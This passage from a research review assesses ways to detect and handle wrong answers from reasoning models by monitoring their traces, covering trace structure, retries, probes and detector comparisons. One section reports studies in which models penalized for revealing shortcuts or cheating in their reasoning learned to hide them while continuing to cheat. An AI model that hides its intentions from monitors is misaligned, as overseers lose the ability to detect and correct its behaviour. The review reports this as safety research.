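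Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, gives the condition for a net gain. Let π be the monitor's precision, R the share of flagged wrong answers that a retry repairs, and D the share of flagged correct answers that it damages. With N flags, a retry repairs NπR answers and damages N(1 − π)D. It therefore raises accuracy only if

π > D / (R + D)

Hegde tested retrying flagged answers on GSM8K with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak model from 2023, and a monitor that relied partly on checking the arithmetic in the trace. The monitor flagged 540 of 1,319 answers with a precision of 87.6%, but a retry repaired only 12.3% of wrong answers. Better repair would have helped this model much more than better detection. Even if all 540 flagged answers had been wrong, retries at that rate would have corrected only about 66 of them, raising accuracy by five percentage points. None of the retry policies that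 Hegde tested improved accuracy significantly.

### Which failures can another attempt fix?

Some failures come from a shortage of tokens rather than a lack of ability. Bulut tested this with two small models, Ministral-3 3B and Gemma-4 E4B, on MATH problems of intermediate difficulty. Each model tried each problem four times at each of four token limits, starting from scratch each time. Bulut counted a problem as solved at a given limit if at least three of the four attempts were right. The results exclude problems that the model could solve almost immediately.

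As the token limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192, the share of problems that Ministral-3 solved rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4's share stayed between 10% and 12%. Raising the limit would therefore fix most of Ministral-3's failures but almost none of Gemma-4's. On 18 of 40 problems, Gemma-4's success rate fell at least once as the limit increased, although rates based on four attempts are noisy.

Either kind of failure could produce a long trace, so a user can't tell from a length-based flag whether to raise the token limit. Bulut notes that a deployer can learn which kind is more common by measuring success at a few limits. The measurement requires problems with known answers, but it only has to be done once for each model and type of task.

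Bulut also compared continuing an unfinished trace with starting again, with the same total number of generated tokens. Continuing did better in all nine exactly matched comparisons, by a median of 31 percentage points. But these traces had already reached a point from which Ministral-3 usually succeeded. The result is a reason not to abandon promising traces, and it doesn't apply directly to traces flagged by a monitor.

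In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) sorted failures by what could fix them. They worked mainly with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and counted a problem as failed if at least one of ten attempts was wrong. Besides retrying, they tried making the choice of one token more random and blending the model's predictions with those of the same model before reasoning training.

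Of 1,423 failed problems, retrying was enough for 43%. For another 37%, retries failed at least half the time and a different intervention did at least five percentage points better. No intervention worked for the remaining 20%. The pool includes problems that the models usually solved, so retrying would probably fix a smaller share of persistent failures.

Islah and colleagues grouped the failures using token probabilities, not the text or structure of the trace. Retrying rescued 65% of the problems in one group and 40% in another, so knowing a failure's group helps predict whether it is fixable. But choosing an intervention for each group rescued only slightly more problems than retrying everything, 891 compared with 860. Even this small gain may be overstated, because the researchers chose each group's intervention using the same results. They also counted a problem as rescued if any of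 three attempts was right, and a user without an answer key would still have to work out which one that was.

### Choosing among several attempts

Choosing among attempts at the same problem requires a signal that differs between them, such as the failed-step fraction. When Feng and colleagues chose the attempt with the lowest fraction out of 64, they scored roughly 5 to 13 percentage points higher on AIME 2025 than with a random choice. This method also helped every model on GPQA-Diamond. Choosing by length or review ratio helped most models, but usually by less.

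AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gain of ten points means solving three more. The published error bars come from resampling the 64 attempts, not the problems, so they understate how much the gain might change on a different test. Feng and colleagues compared the failed-step fraction only with a random choice and the other two signals. Someone who has already generated 64 attempts could instead take a majority vote, which needs no graphs.

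Jiang and colleagues compared their tree classifier with a vote. They generated ten attempts at each problem and kept only problems that the model had answered wrongly at least twice. Their other baselines were choosing the shortest response and using two reward models, which are trained to score answers. One reward model scored the whole response and the other scored each step.

| Method | LiveCodeBench, R1-Distill-32B | LiveCodeBench, QwQ-32B | MATH, R1-Distill-32B | MATH, QwQ-32B |
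|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best tree score | 61.5% | 52.6% | 66.0% | 67.8% |
| Shortest response | 56.9% | 47.4% | 56.7% | 55.9% |
| Reward model, whole response | 50.8% | 42.1% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Reward model, each step | 55.4% | 50.9% | 63.9% | 57.6% |
| Majority vote | not reported | not reported | 80.4% | 71.2% |
| Vote weighted by tree score | not reported | not reported | 82.5% | 71.2% |

For the step-by-step reward model with R1-Distill-32B on LiveCodeBench, the paper's text implies a score of 55.4%, but a table in the appendix lists 62.89%, which would put the reward model ahead of the tree. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because the other results in that column fit a test of 65 problems, on which a score of 62.89% is impossible. The appendix also lists 62.89% as a MATH result.

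The tree classifier chose better single answers than the other methods, but on MATH a plain majority vote beat it by 14 points for one model and 3 for the other. Weighting the vote by tree score added about two correct answers out of 97 problems for R1-Distill-32B and none for QwQ-32B.

Structural scores are more clearly useful on programming tasks, where a user can't just count matching answers because two correct programs rarely have identical text. The gain is still modest. Judging by the percentages, choosing responses with the tree classifier solved three more problems for each model than choosing the shortest response did.

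None of Althoubi's 280 comparisons significantly favored weighted voting after correction for multiple tests, which suggests that the two extra problems on MATH may be due to chance. Even before correction, only five had p-values below 0.05, when 14 would be expected by chance. In the 1.5% of cases where the weighted and plain votes differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in the rest of those cases, the net gain was about 0.2 percentage points.

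Voting leaves little room for improvement when a model is usually right. The two Qwen3 models got fewer than half of their eight attempts right on an average of 13.6% of problems with reasoning on and 36.9% with it off. Their wrong answers also agreed with each other more often with reasoning on, which makes it harder for a few correct attempts to win the vote.

Althoubi's result covers weighting the votes, not choosing a single attempt or discarding suspicious attempts before voting. It also comes from eight attempts per problem, so it doesn't rule out a gain with 64. Comparing the failed-step fraction directly with a majority vote, using the attempts Feng and colleagues generated, would be more informative.

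### Removing an abandoned branch

To edit a trace, the user has to know where the harmful part begins, and a score for the whole attempt doesn't show that. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet locate the abandoned branches in wrong traces on HARP math problems, 80 from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b. They cut each trace off just after a branch in one version and just before it in another. In a third version, they replaced the branch with a short summary. The model then continued each version eight times, with no token limit.

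| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing a branch from a trace raised the share of correct continuations by about 8 to 14 percentage points. Feng and colleagues conclude that an approach the model has abandoned still biases its later reasoning. They describe both the branch removal and the choice among 64 attempts as causal evidence, but only the branch removal changes a trace and measures what happens next.

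Choosing among finished attempts shows that the failed-step fraction predicts correctness. But choosing attempts this way would work just as well if abandoned steps were only a symptom of another problem, such as a misunderstanding at the start. The editing experiment holds the problem, the model and all the earlier steps fixed, so the difference in accuracy must come from keeping or removing the branch.

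The experiment still doesn't show that abandoned branches do harm in general, because it used only traces that ended in a wrong answer. Suppose that the model has a 22% chance of success just before an abandoned branch, and that one branch in five raises this to 90% while the other four lower it to 5%. The average afterwards is still 22%, so abandoned branches make no difference on average. But nearly all the traces that end in a wrong answer contain the worse kind of branch, so continuations from just after the branch in these traces succeed only about 7% of the time. Removing the branch from these traces would raise success from 7% to 22%, a gain as large as the one for DeepSeek-R1's last branches.

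So the branches in these traces probably lowered the chance of success, but the average effect of an abandoned branch could be much smaller. Running the same edits on correct traces would help measure the average effect, since ruling out a bad idea might sometimes be useful. Removing an equally long stretch of successful reasoning would also be a useful control, because cutting a branch shortens the trace.

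A user could start again instead of editing the trace, but Feng and colleagues don't include that option in this comparison. For both models, cutting back to the first abandoned branch worked better than removing only the last one. This leaves open whether a complete restart would do as well, without anyone having to find the branch. Editing also requires a system that lets the user supply part of the trace, which rules out services that hide it.

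### Stopping early

An early-stopping rule can use only the part of the trace generated so far. *The Shape of Overthinking* fitted a rule for each of four checkpoints, using features such as the rate of backtracking and the size of the largest burst up to that point. Each rule stops a trace when the estimated chance of a wrong answer is too high. A simpler rule uses only the rate of backtracking, and a length limit keeps only traces that finish before the checkpoint.

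The table gives the accuracy of the Qwen3-8B traces that each rule keeps on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. With no rule, accuracy was 73.2% for 2024 and 64.5% for 2025.

| Checkpoint | Burst rule | Backtracking rate only | Length limit | Stopped by burst rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 words | 73.5%, 64.5% | 73.4%, 64.5% | 10.0%, 6.7% | 22%, 27% |
| 5,000 words | 68.2%, 60.2% | 71.4%, 61.6% | 45.7%, 35.9% | 65%, 49% |
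| 8,000 words | 73.9%, 64.1% | 76.0%, 64.4% | 71.9%, 54.4% | 43%, 45% |
| 12,000 words | 79.4%, 69.3% | 79.1%, 69.4% | 80.6%, 71.7% | 27%, 35% |

*The Shape of Overthinking* emphasizes the burst rule's large advantage over short length limits, but nearly any rule would beat a limit of 2,000 words, which discards almost every trace. Compared with using no rule, the burst rule made almost no difference to accuracy at 2,000 words and lowered it by four to five points at 5,000. It clearly helped only at 12,000 words, where a plain length limit did slightly better.

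The rule could still save computation, but using it to stop traces at 2,000 words seems little better than stopping the same number at random. It stopped about a quarter of the traces, and accuracy among the rest hardly changed, so the stopped traces would apparently have been right about as often as the others.

Burst features also added little, since the backtracking rate alone did at least as well in six of the eight comparisons. All these results come from replaying the rules on finished traces. A live system would also have to score each line for backtracking, and that extra computation could reduce the savings.

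Results from other models are mixed. On GPQA-Diamond, the burst rule changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points in any of three models. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), which studied logic problems, also found that a monitor could flag wrong traces before the final answer in some models but not in others.

### Withholding an answer or asking a person

Withholding an answer or sending it to a reviewer requires only an estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong, which a difficulty signal can provide. Whether either action is worthwhile depends on the monitor's precision and on the expense and harm involved.

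Suppose a correct answer is worth 12 dollars to a user and a wrong one costs 8 dollars, so turning a wrong answer into a right one is worth L = 20 dollars. A retry costs c = 0.10 dollars. A human reviewer charges h = 5 dollars per answer, corrects a share s = 90% of the wrong ones, and never makes a right one wrong. Withholding an answer avoids the 8-dollar loss if it was wrong, but gives up V = 12 dollars if it was right.

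Each action pays if the monitor's precision π exceeds a break-even value:

- **Retry:** π > (D + c/L) / (R + D)
- **Review:** π > h / (sL)
- **Withhold:** π > V / L

The condition for retrying is the same as Hegde's, but with the cost of the retry added. The table shows the net gain in dollars per 1,000 answers at three error rates, for a retry that corrects 30% of flagged wrong answers and for one that corrects 10%. The figures assume that both retries make 10% of flagged correct answers wrong. They use the monitor from the start of this report, which flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones.

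| Action | Break-even precision | 5% wrong (precision 16%) | 20% wrong (precision 47%) | 50% wrong (precision 78%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry, repairs 30% | 26% | −193 | +490 | +1,855 |
| Retry, repairs 10% | 53% | −333 | −70 | +455 |
| Review | 28% | −495 | +1,020 | +4,050 |
| Withhold | 60% | −2,000 | −800 | +1,600 |

When only 5% of answers are wrong, every action on a flag loses money, because about five in six flags are false alarms. Review becomes profitable when about 10% of answers are wrong. When 20% of 1,000 answers are wrong, the monitor flags 140 wrong answers and 160 correct ones. Reviewing those 300 gains $1,020, while reviewing 300 answers at random would lose $420 and reviewing all 1,000 would lose $1,400.

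Withholding has the highest break-even precision in this example because it discards so many useful answers. Its break-even precision would be lower if wrong answers cost much more, as they might in medicine. With a loss of $100 for each wrong answer, withholding would break even at a precision of about 11%.

The last column probably overstates the gains from retrying. The table keeps the repair rate fixed as errors become more common, but failures on harder tasks are usually harder to repair, as they were for DeepSeek-R1 on CRUXEval. A cutoff that drifts on new tasks would also change the precision. Before using a monitor, a deployer can estimate R and D by retrying a sample of flagged answers, both correct and incorrect, that someone has checked.

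## When does a structural flag fail, and what else could catch those errors?

A structural monitor misses errors in traces that look ordinary, and it gives no warning when a model reaches a right answer through bad reasoning. It can also fail when padding or new training changes the trace but not the answer. Probes on a model's activations catch a few more errors on familiar tasks, but in one comparison they did worse than trace length on new tasks.

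### Wrong answers with ordinary traces

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 language models strings of identical items and asked the models to count them. The models counted reliably up to some length, typically about 50 items, and then failed abruptly. With help from a language model, the researchers classified 697 traces that ended in failure. In 434 (62%), the returned answer didn't follow from the visible reasoning.

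Correct traces on short lists looked much like failed ones on lists a few dozen items longer, and several models used the same template for both. The table groups the failures, and its last column is inferred from the descriptions because Dai and Fan did not test a structural monitor.

| What went wrong | Traces | Likely form of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeated the count until it ran out of tokens | 140 | Very long and repetitive |
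| It listed items far past the true end | 96 | Long |
| The answer never reached the reply | 55 | Varied, but the user can tell that no answer arrived |
| It stopped counting at a round number | 125 | An ordinary count |
| It miscounted the last group | 95 | An ordinary count |
| It named an answer first and then "confirmed" it | 57 | Several checks that all agree |
| It applied a valid formula to a number it had not measured | 56 | A short calculation |
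| It described a method without carrying it out | 47 | Short and tidy |
| It counted its own faulty copy of the list | 26 | An ordinary count |

The last six rows cover 406 traces, or 58% of the failures. A monitor that flags long or heavily branched traces would probably miss most of them.

Some traces would mislead a structural monitor. One model gave a wrong count for 37 items after writing "I've performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count". That sentence has a checking phrase and no hedges, so it would get the best possible hedge-to-verify ratio. Another model gave up its tally at 93, wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", and was right, but the abandoned tally would raise its failed-step fraction.

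Trace length was also a weak signal when the model gave an answer. On lists longer than a model's usual limit, the median trace had about 2,100 tokens for a correct count and 2,700 for a wrong one. Traces that gave no number had a median of 6,400 tokens, and nearly all of them had hit the token limit.

Counting identical items is an unusual task because a model can't tie a note to a particular item in the list. Ordinary-looking failures may be less common in math or programming, although Jiang and colleagues found some. Reasoning that the researchers never received may also have supported some of the 434 answers, since some providers return only a summary.

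Li and colleagues, who studied abandoned branches in logic puzzles, point out more generally that common warning signs, such as repeated phrases and words that announce a change of direction, don't show how one step depends on earlier ones. A step that uses the wrong earlier result can have the same wording and length as a correct step.

### Right answers with invalid reasoning

A monitor that flags wrong answers can miss invalid reasoning behind correct ones, and such reasoning is more common on harder problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, the share of correct answers that had an invalid trace rose from 0.5% to 31.6% as problem depth increased from 15 to 23 operations.

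A wrong step can still produce the right number. In one of the study's examples, a step should add quantity Q to another number, but a model could add quantity A by mistake and get the same sum, because both equal 21. The checking program rejects this because the step uses an input the problem doesn't call for.

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. None of these traces had an arithmetic error, so rechecking the arithmetic would not have caught any of them. A program could reject 366 from the text alone, mostly because they didn't follow the required format. The other 384 had proper form, and the program found the fault only by comparing the steps with the problem.

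The model answered 2,376 of 4,096 problems correctly at this depth. A perfect monitor of answers would flag the other 1,720 and pass the 750 correct answers that had invalid traces. A perfect monitor of reasoning would flag those 750, so at most 70% of its flags (1,720 of 2,470) would be on wrong answers. Someone who needs only the final answer would prefer the answer monitor, but a teacher who wants to use the derivation needs the reasoning monitor.

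These models had only 124 million parameters and learned from synthetic problems, so the percentages don't carry over to current reasoning models. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found rare cases in which larger models' written reasoning misrepresented how they reached an answer, even with naturally worded questions. It concludes that traces are better for flagging unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones.

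### Longer traces with no new information

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested what happens to uncertainty scores when a trace grows but the answer stays the same. They used Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and 24 short factual questions such as "What color is snow?":

1. They got an answer from the model with an empty reasoning section.
2. They filled that section with "1, 2, 3, …" and placed the same answer after it.
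3. They repeated this at 100 lengths, up to 20,000 tokens, and checked each time that the model would still choose the same answer.

Scores that sum a quantity over all tokens rose with the padding, because each number in it added a little to the total. Scores that average over tokens moved toward the value for plain counting, which is very predictable text. Scores taken at a single position changed much less.

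Structural features should divide in the same way. Suppose someone adds eight steps of counting to the successful branch of the eight-step trace about multiples of 3 and 5, and the answer stays 47. The number of steps doubles, so a monitor based on length would rate the answer as more likely to be wrong. The failed-step fraction falls from 3/8 to 3/16, so a monitor based on that fraction would rate it as more likely to be right.

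The experiment shows that the scores can change for no good reason, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because models don't normally count to 20,000 before naming the color of snow. A milder form of this behavior is common, though, in models that write long traces for nearly everything.

### What training does to the signal

Developers often train models to reason more briefly, which saves computation. Trace length can still help predict wrong answers after this training, as it did for the concise model in *Concise-9B*, but that result doesn't show how well a monitor fitted before the training would work afterward.

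The effect of training that shortens traces depends on which traces get shorter. In the earlier example, correct traces average 4,000 tokens, wrong ones average 7,000, and the cutoff is 5,500. If training halves every trace, the AUROC stays at 0.86, but the cutoff catches about 2% of wrong answers instead of 77%. Lowering the cutoff would fix this. If training mainly shortens the wrong traces, so that the averages become 3,000 and 4,000 with the original standard deviation of 2,000, the AUROC falls to 0.64, and changing the cutoff would not restore it.

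Training data can also change the form of a trace directly. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, models trained on traces that computed every quantity in a problem, needed or not, added about 2.5 unneeded quantities per trace at 15 operations. Models trained on minimal traces added almost none.

In a more drastic test, the researchers scrambled the words in the first tenth of the sentences in each training trace. The resulting model answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58.0% for the original, even though none of its traces was valid. Stable accuracy after retraining therefore doesn't guarantee that the traces have kept their form or meaning.

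Penalizing what a model writes can hide the behavior that a monitor is meant to detect. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberate experiment in which a model penalized for writing about its intention to cheat learned to hide the intention and still cheated. Google reported an accidental case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

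This evidence concerns what the trace disclosed rather than its structure, but it is still a reason not to train a model against its own structural monitor. For example, a penalty on backtracking could teach a model to leave out the word "wait" while making the same mistakes. The monitor would then raise fewer flags, and the developer might mistake this for an improvement.

### Which traces users can get

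A monitor can use only what the provider returns. Anyone who runs an open model can see the full trace. Anthropic returns a summary or an empty field, and OpenAI returns a summary and a token count.

| What the user receives | Features that remain | Features lost or unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | All features of the text | None |
| Summary | Ratio of hedges to checks | Length, number and timing of steps, failed-step fraction |
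| Token count | Length | All features of the text |
| Neither | None | All |

A summary can still be useful, as Pandey and colleagues found with the hedge-to-verify ratio. It is a poor basis for the failed-step fraction because it may leave out abandoned attempts. A user who also gets a token count can use the ratio and the length together.

The reasoning text a provider returns may not be the original trace. When Dai and Fan retrieved stored responses from the service they had used, 117 of 122 configurations with reasoning switched on included reasoning text, but for some providers it was a paraphrase of a hidden trace. If a provider reports far more reasoning tokens than the text contains, such as 5,000 compared with 400, the text is probably a summary.

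Dai and Fan warn that outsiders can't check how providers count reasoning tokens. They tested 90 models both with and without reasoning, and for eight of them the provider ignored the request to turn reasoning off. A monitor based on length should therefore use measured token counts rather than assume that the setting worked.

### Probes on hidden states

Someone with access to a model's activations can train a probe instead. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that a small probe could predict whether a reasoning model's intermediate answers were correct. Using the probe to stop traces early could also save tokens, because the models often kept rechecking answers that the probe already rated as very likely right.

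*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison of activations with structural features on the same traces. The comparison covers 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models on hard math problems. One classifier used activations, and the others used 11 features of the text, including the number of sentences, the frequency of backtracking and checking sentences, and the transitions between kinds of sentences. The table shows AUROC on new problems.

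| Classifier | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Text features, boosted decision trees | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |

The probe did better than the text features, but by less than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful gain. Adding its score to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, to roughly the level of the probe alone, so most of what the probe contributed was available from simple features of the text. This was a pooled evaluation, so problem difficulty probably explains part of every score. After the researchers removed the effects of length, difficulty and three other variables, the probe's AUROC was 0.729 for the 4B model and 0.722 for the 8B model.

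Subhnil and colleagues also tested which wrong traces the probe missed. They had the model continue each wrong trace several times from different points, and treated a point as hopeless if at most 10% of the continuations from that point or any later one succeeded. The table shows the share of wrong traces that the probe rated at least 50% likely to be correct.

| Type of failure | Missed, Qwen3-4B | Missed, Qwen3-8B |
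|---|---|---|
| Hopeless from the start | 72% | 80% |
| Became hopeless at a particular step | 71% | 81% |
| Still recoverable at the end | 49% | 47% |

The probe was therefore best at catching the failures that another attempt could most easily fix, which is useful for deciding when to retry. These miss rates depend on the cutoff, and a stricter one would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. A second probe, trained differently on the same activations, ranked the last two types in the opposite order, so the activations alone don't determine which failures a probe misses. The researchers did not measure which failures the text features missed.

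Finding the step at which a trace became hopeless was much harder. For the 4B model, a probe trained for this task came within two steps of the correct one 46.3% of the time, while a rule that always picked the same fraction of the way through the trace did so 46.9% of the time. Traces became hopeless late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* found that most first errors come early. Both can be true, because a model may still be able to correct an early error for much of the trace.

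Sampling continuations located the step within the same margin in 80.4% of cases, but this result favors the method because the same samples were used to define the correct location. The method also takes a lot of compute. The search tested an average of 6.6 points per trace with at least four continuations at each, or about 26 continuations of up to 4,096 tokens.

### Do probes work on new tasks?

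Braun and colleagues tested the probe design from *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* on four benchmarks and three open models. They trained the probe on 256 answers from one benchmark, chose its settings with another 256, and tested it on the rest of that benchmark and on the other three. The table compares its average AUROC with that of trace length and of U-Lens, their own method.

| Model | Probe, same benchmark | Probe, new benchmark | Length | U-Lens |
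|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.818 | 0.597 | 0.701 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.677 | 0.743 |
| Magistral 1.1 (24B) | 0.774 | 0.660 | 0.678 | 0.657 |

The probe was about ten points better than length on a familiar benchmark, but on a new one it was worse than length for all three models. Gemma 4's average is low partly because the probe trained on TriviaQA scored exactly 0.5 on every other benchmark. Without that probe, the average is about 0.63, still below length. The probe's results come from one set of sampled answers and the others from three, but the difference for Gemma 4 is too large for this to matter much.

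U-Lens needs activations but no answer key. It measures how closely the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning matches directions associated with words of doubt rather than certainty, then multiplies this by the average token entropy. Its AUROC averaged 0.711 over the three models, compared with 0.686 for length.

U-Lens adds more than that small lead suggests. When Braun and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the AUROC of U-Lens fell by only 1.8 points. The AUROC of length fell to 0.524, as it must when the lengths are nearly equal. Someone who already uses length could therefore gain from adding U-Lens, though Braun and colleagues did not test that combination.

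### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which internal features of a model influenced its output, so it describes the model's computation rather than the text it writes. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to predict whether individual reasoning steps were correct. They replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with substitutes whose features are easier to interpret, and built one graph for each step. A classifier then predicted the step's correctness from properties such as the graph's density and the number of active features.

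| Task | Attribution graphs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 |
| Synthetic true-or-false logic | 0.759 | 0.588 |
| GSM8K | 0.702 | 0.626 |

These AUROCs are for single steps, so they aren't comparable with the scores for final answers. The other methods used token probabilities or activations, not length or branching, and none was compared with a structural monitor on the same traces.

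False alarms would be a serious problem on GSM8K, where the classifier had to flag 80% of the correct steps to catch 95% of the wrong ones. It also transferred badly. When trained on arithmetic, it scored 0.570 on GSM8K, below the best method that needed no training.

Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation for practical checking. They also chose a model without reasoning training because backtracking would have made the graphs harder to interpret. The method's main advantage is that it can help explain an error. The researchers corrected some of the model's mistakes by changing single internal features that they found using the graphs.

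### Models and people who read the trace

A reader could find a misread problem or a false step in a well-structured trace. But when models in *ReasonOps* reread their own traces, they did little better than guessing at which attempts at the same problem were wrong, and much worse than predictions based on the sequence of operators.

*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* compared probes, word-frequency methods, language models and human reviewers on nine trace-analysis tasks. The language models and human reviewers often did no better than chance, and no method was best on every task. The tasks were not specifically about wrong answers, and the researchers chose cases in which the trace omits or misrepresents what drove the model's behavior. The models and reviewers may do better when the mistake is in the text.

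Long traces are also hard for people to check. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described them as too long, repetitive and badly organized. They had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when a trace contained branches or self-corrections, and some searched the web or used their own knowledge instead.

A structural monitor tends to flag this kind of trace, so flagged answers may take longer to review than typical ones. Reviewers may do better to check these answers independently, for example by running the program or solving the problem another way.

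### Detectors that depend on the final answer

Some detectors process the whole trace but get much of their information from its last line. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* tested this with ten sampled responses per question, from five models on four benchmarks. Its FORCE test replaces the final answer in every response with the correct one, and its REMOVE test deletes the sentences that announce the answer. Both tests keep the reasoning and the original right-or-wrong labels, so a detector that relies on the reasoning should still work.

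The table shows AUROC for three detectors. RACE combines the consistency of the reasoning with that of the answers. The second detector is a version of semantic entropy, and TRACT is the study's own method.

| Detector | GPQA, Gemma-3-27B: FORCE | GPQA, Gemma-3-27B: REMOVE | MATH-500, gpt-oss-120b: FORCE | MATH-500, gpt-oss-120b: REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.243 | 0.590 | 0.569 | 0.638 |
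| Semantic entropy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.774 |
| TRACT | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.694 | 0.697 |

With the correct answer inserted, RACE ranked the GPQA questions in nearly the reverse of the right order. Semantic entropy scored exactly 0.5 because it measures disagreement among answers, and all ten were identical.

TRACT was almost certain to pass these tests because it removes the answer announcements before computing its features. Length and the failed-step fraction should also pass, because changing the last line barely affects them. As the study acknowledges, passing doesn't show that a detector checks the logic of the steps. Although TRACT passed, it ranked answers slightly worse than chance for one model on one benchmark.

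Relying on the final answer is a fault only in a detector that is meant to judge reasoning, and it can help when the goal is to catch wrong answers. On unmodified responses, combining TRACT with the best of the other detectors raised TRACT's average AUROC by 5 to 20 points, depending on the model. Choosing the best detector after seeing the results inflates these gains, but exact agreement among the answers was one of the two most consistent detectors to combine with TRACT.

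### Access and cost

| Detector | What it needs | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | A token count | Almost none |
| Text features in Subhnil and colleagues | Full trace and graded answers | Very little |
| Probe | Activations and graded answers | Very little once trained |
| U-Lens | Activations and token probabilities | Very little |
| Attribution graphs | Full access to the model, trained substitutes for its parts, and graded steps | A graph for every step |
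| A model that reads the trace | Full trace | One pass over the trace |
| TRACT | Text of several attempts | Nine more attempts if the user samples ten |

A customer who gets only text can't use the probes, U-Lens or attribution graphs. Someone who runs an open model can combine a probe with text features using little extra compute, but none of these studies reports how many wrong answers one method catches and the other misses. A deployer could measure this by running both on the same graded answers. If the two methods miss mostly the same errors, a second flag adds little, and the deployer would do better to check more answers by hand.
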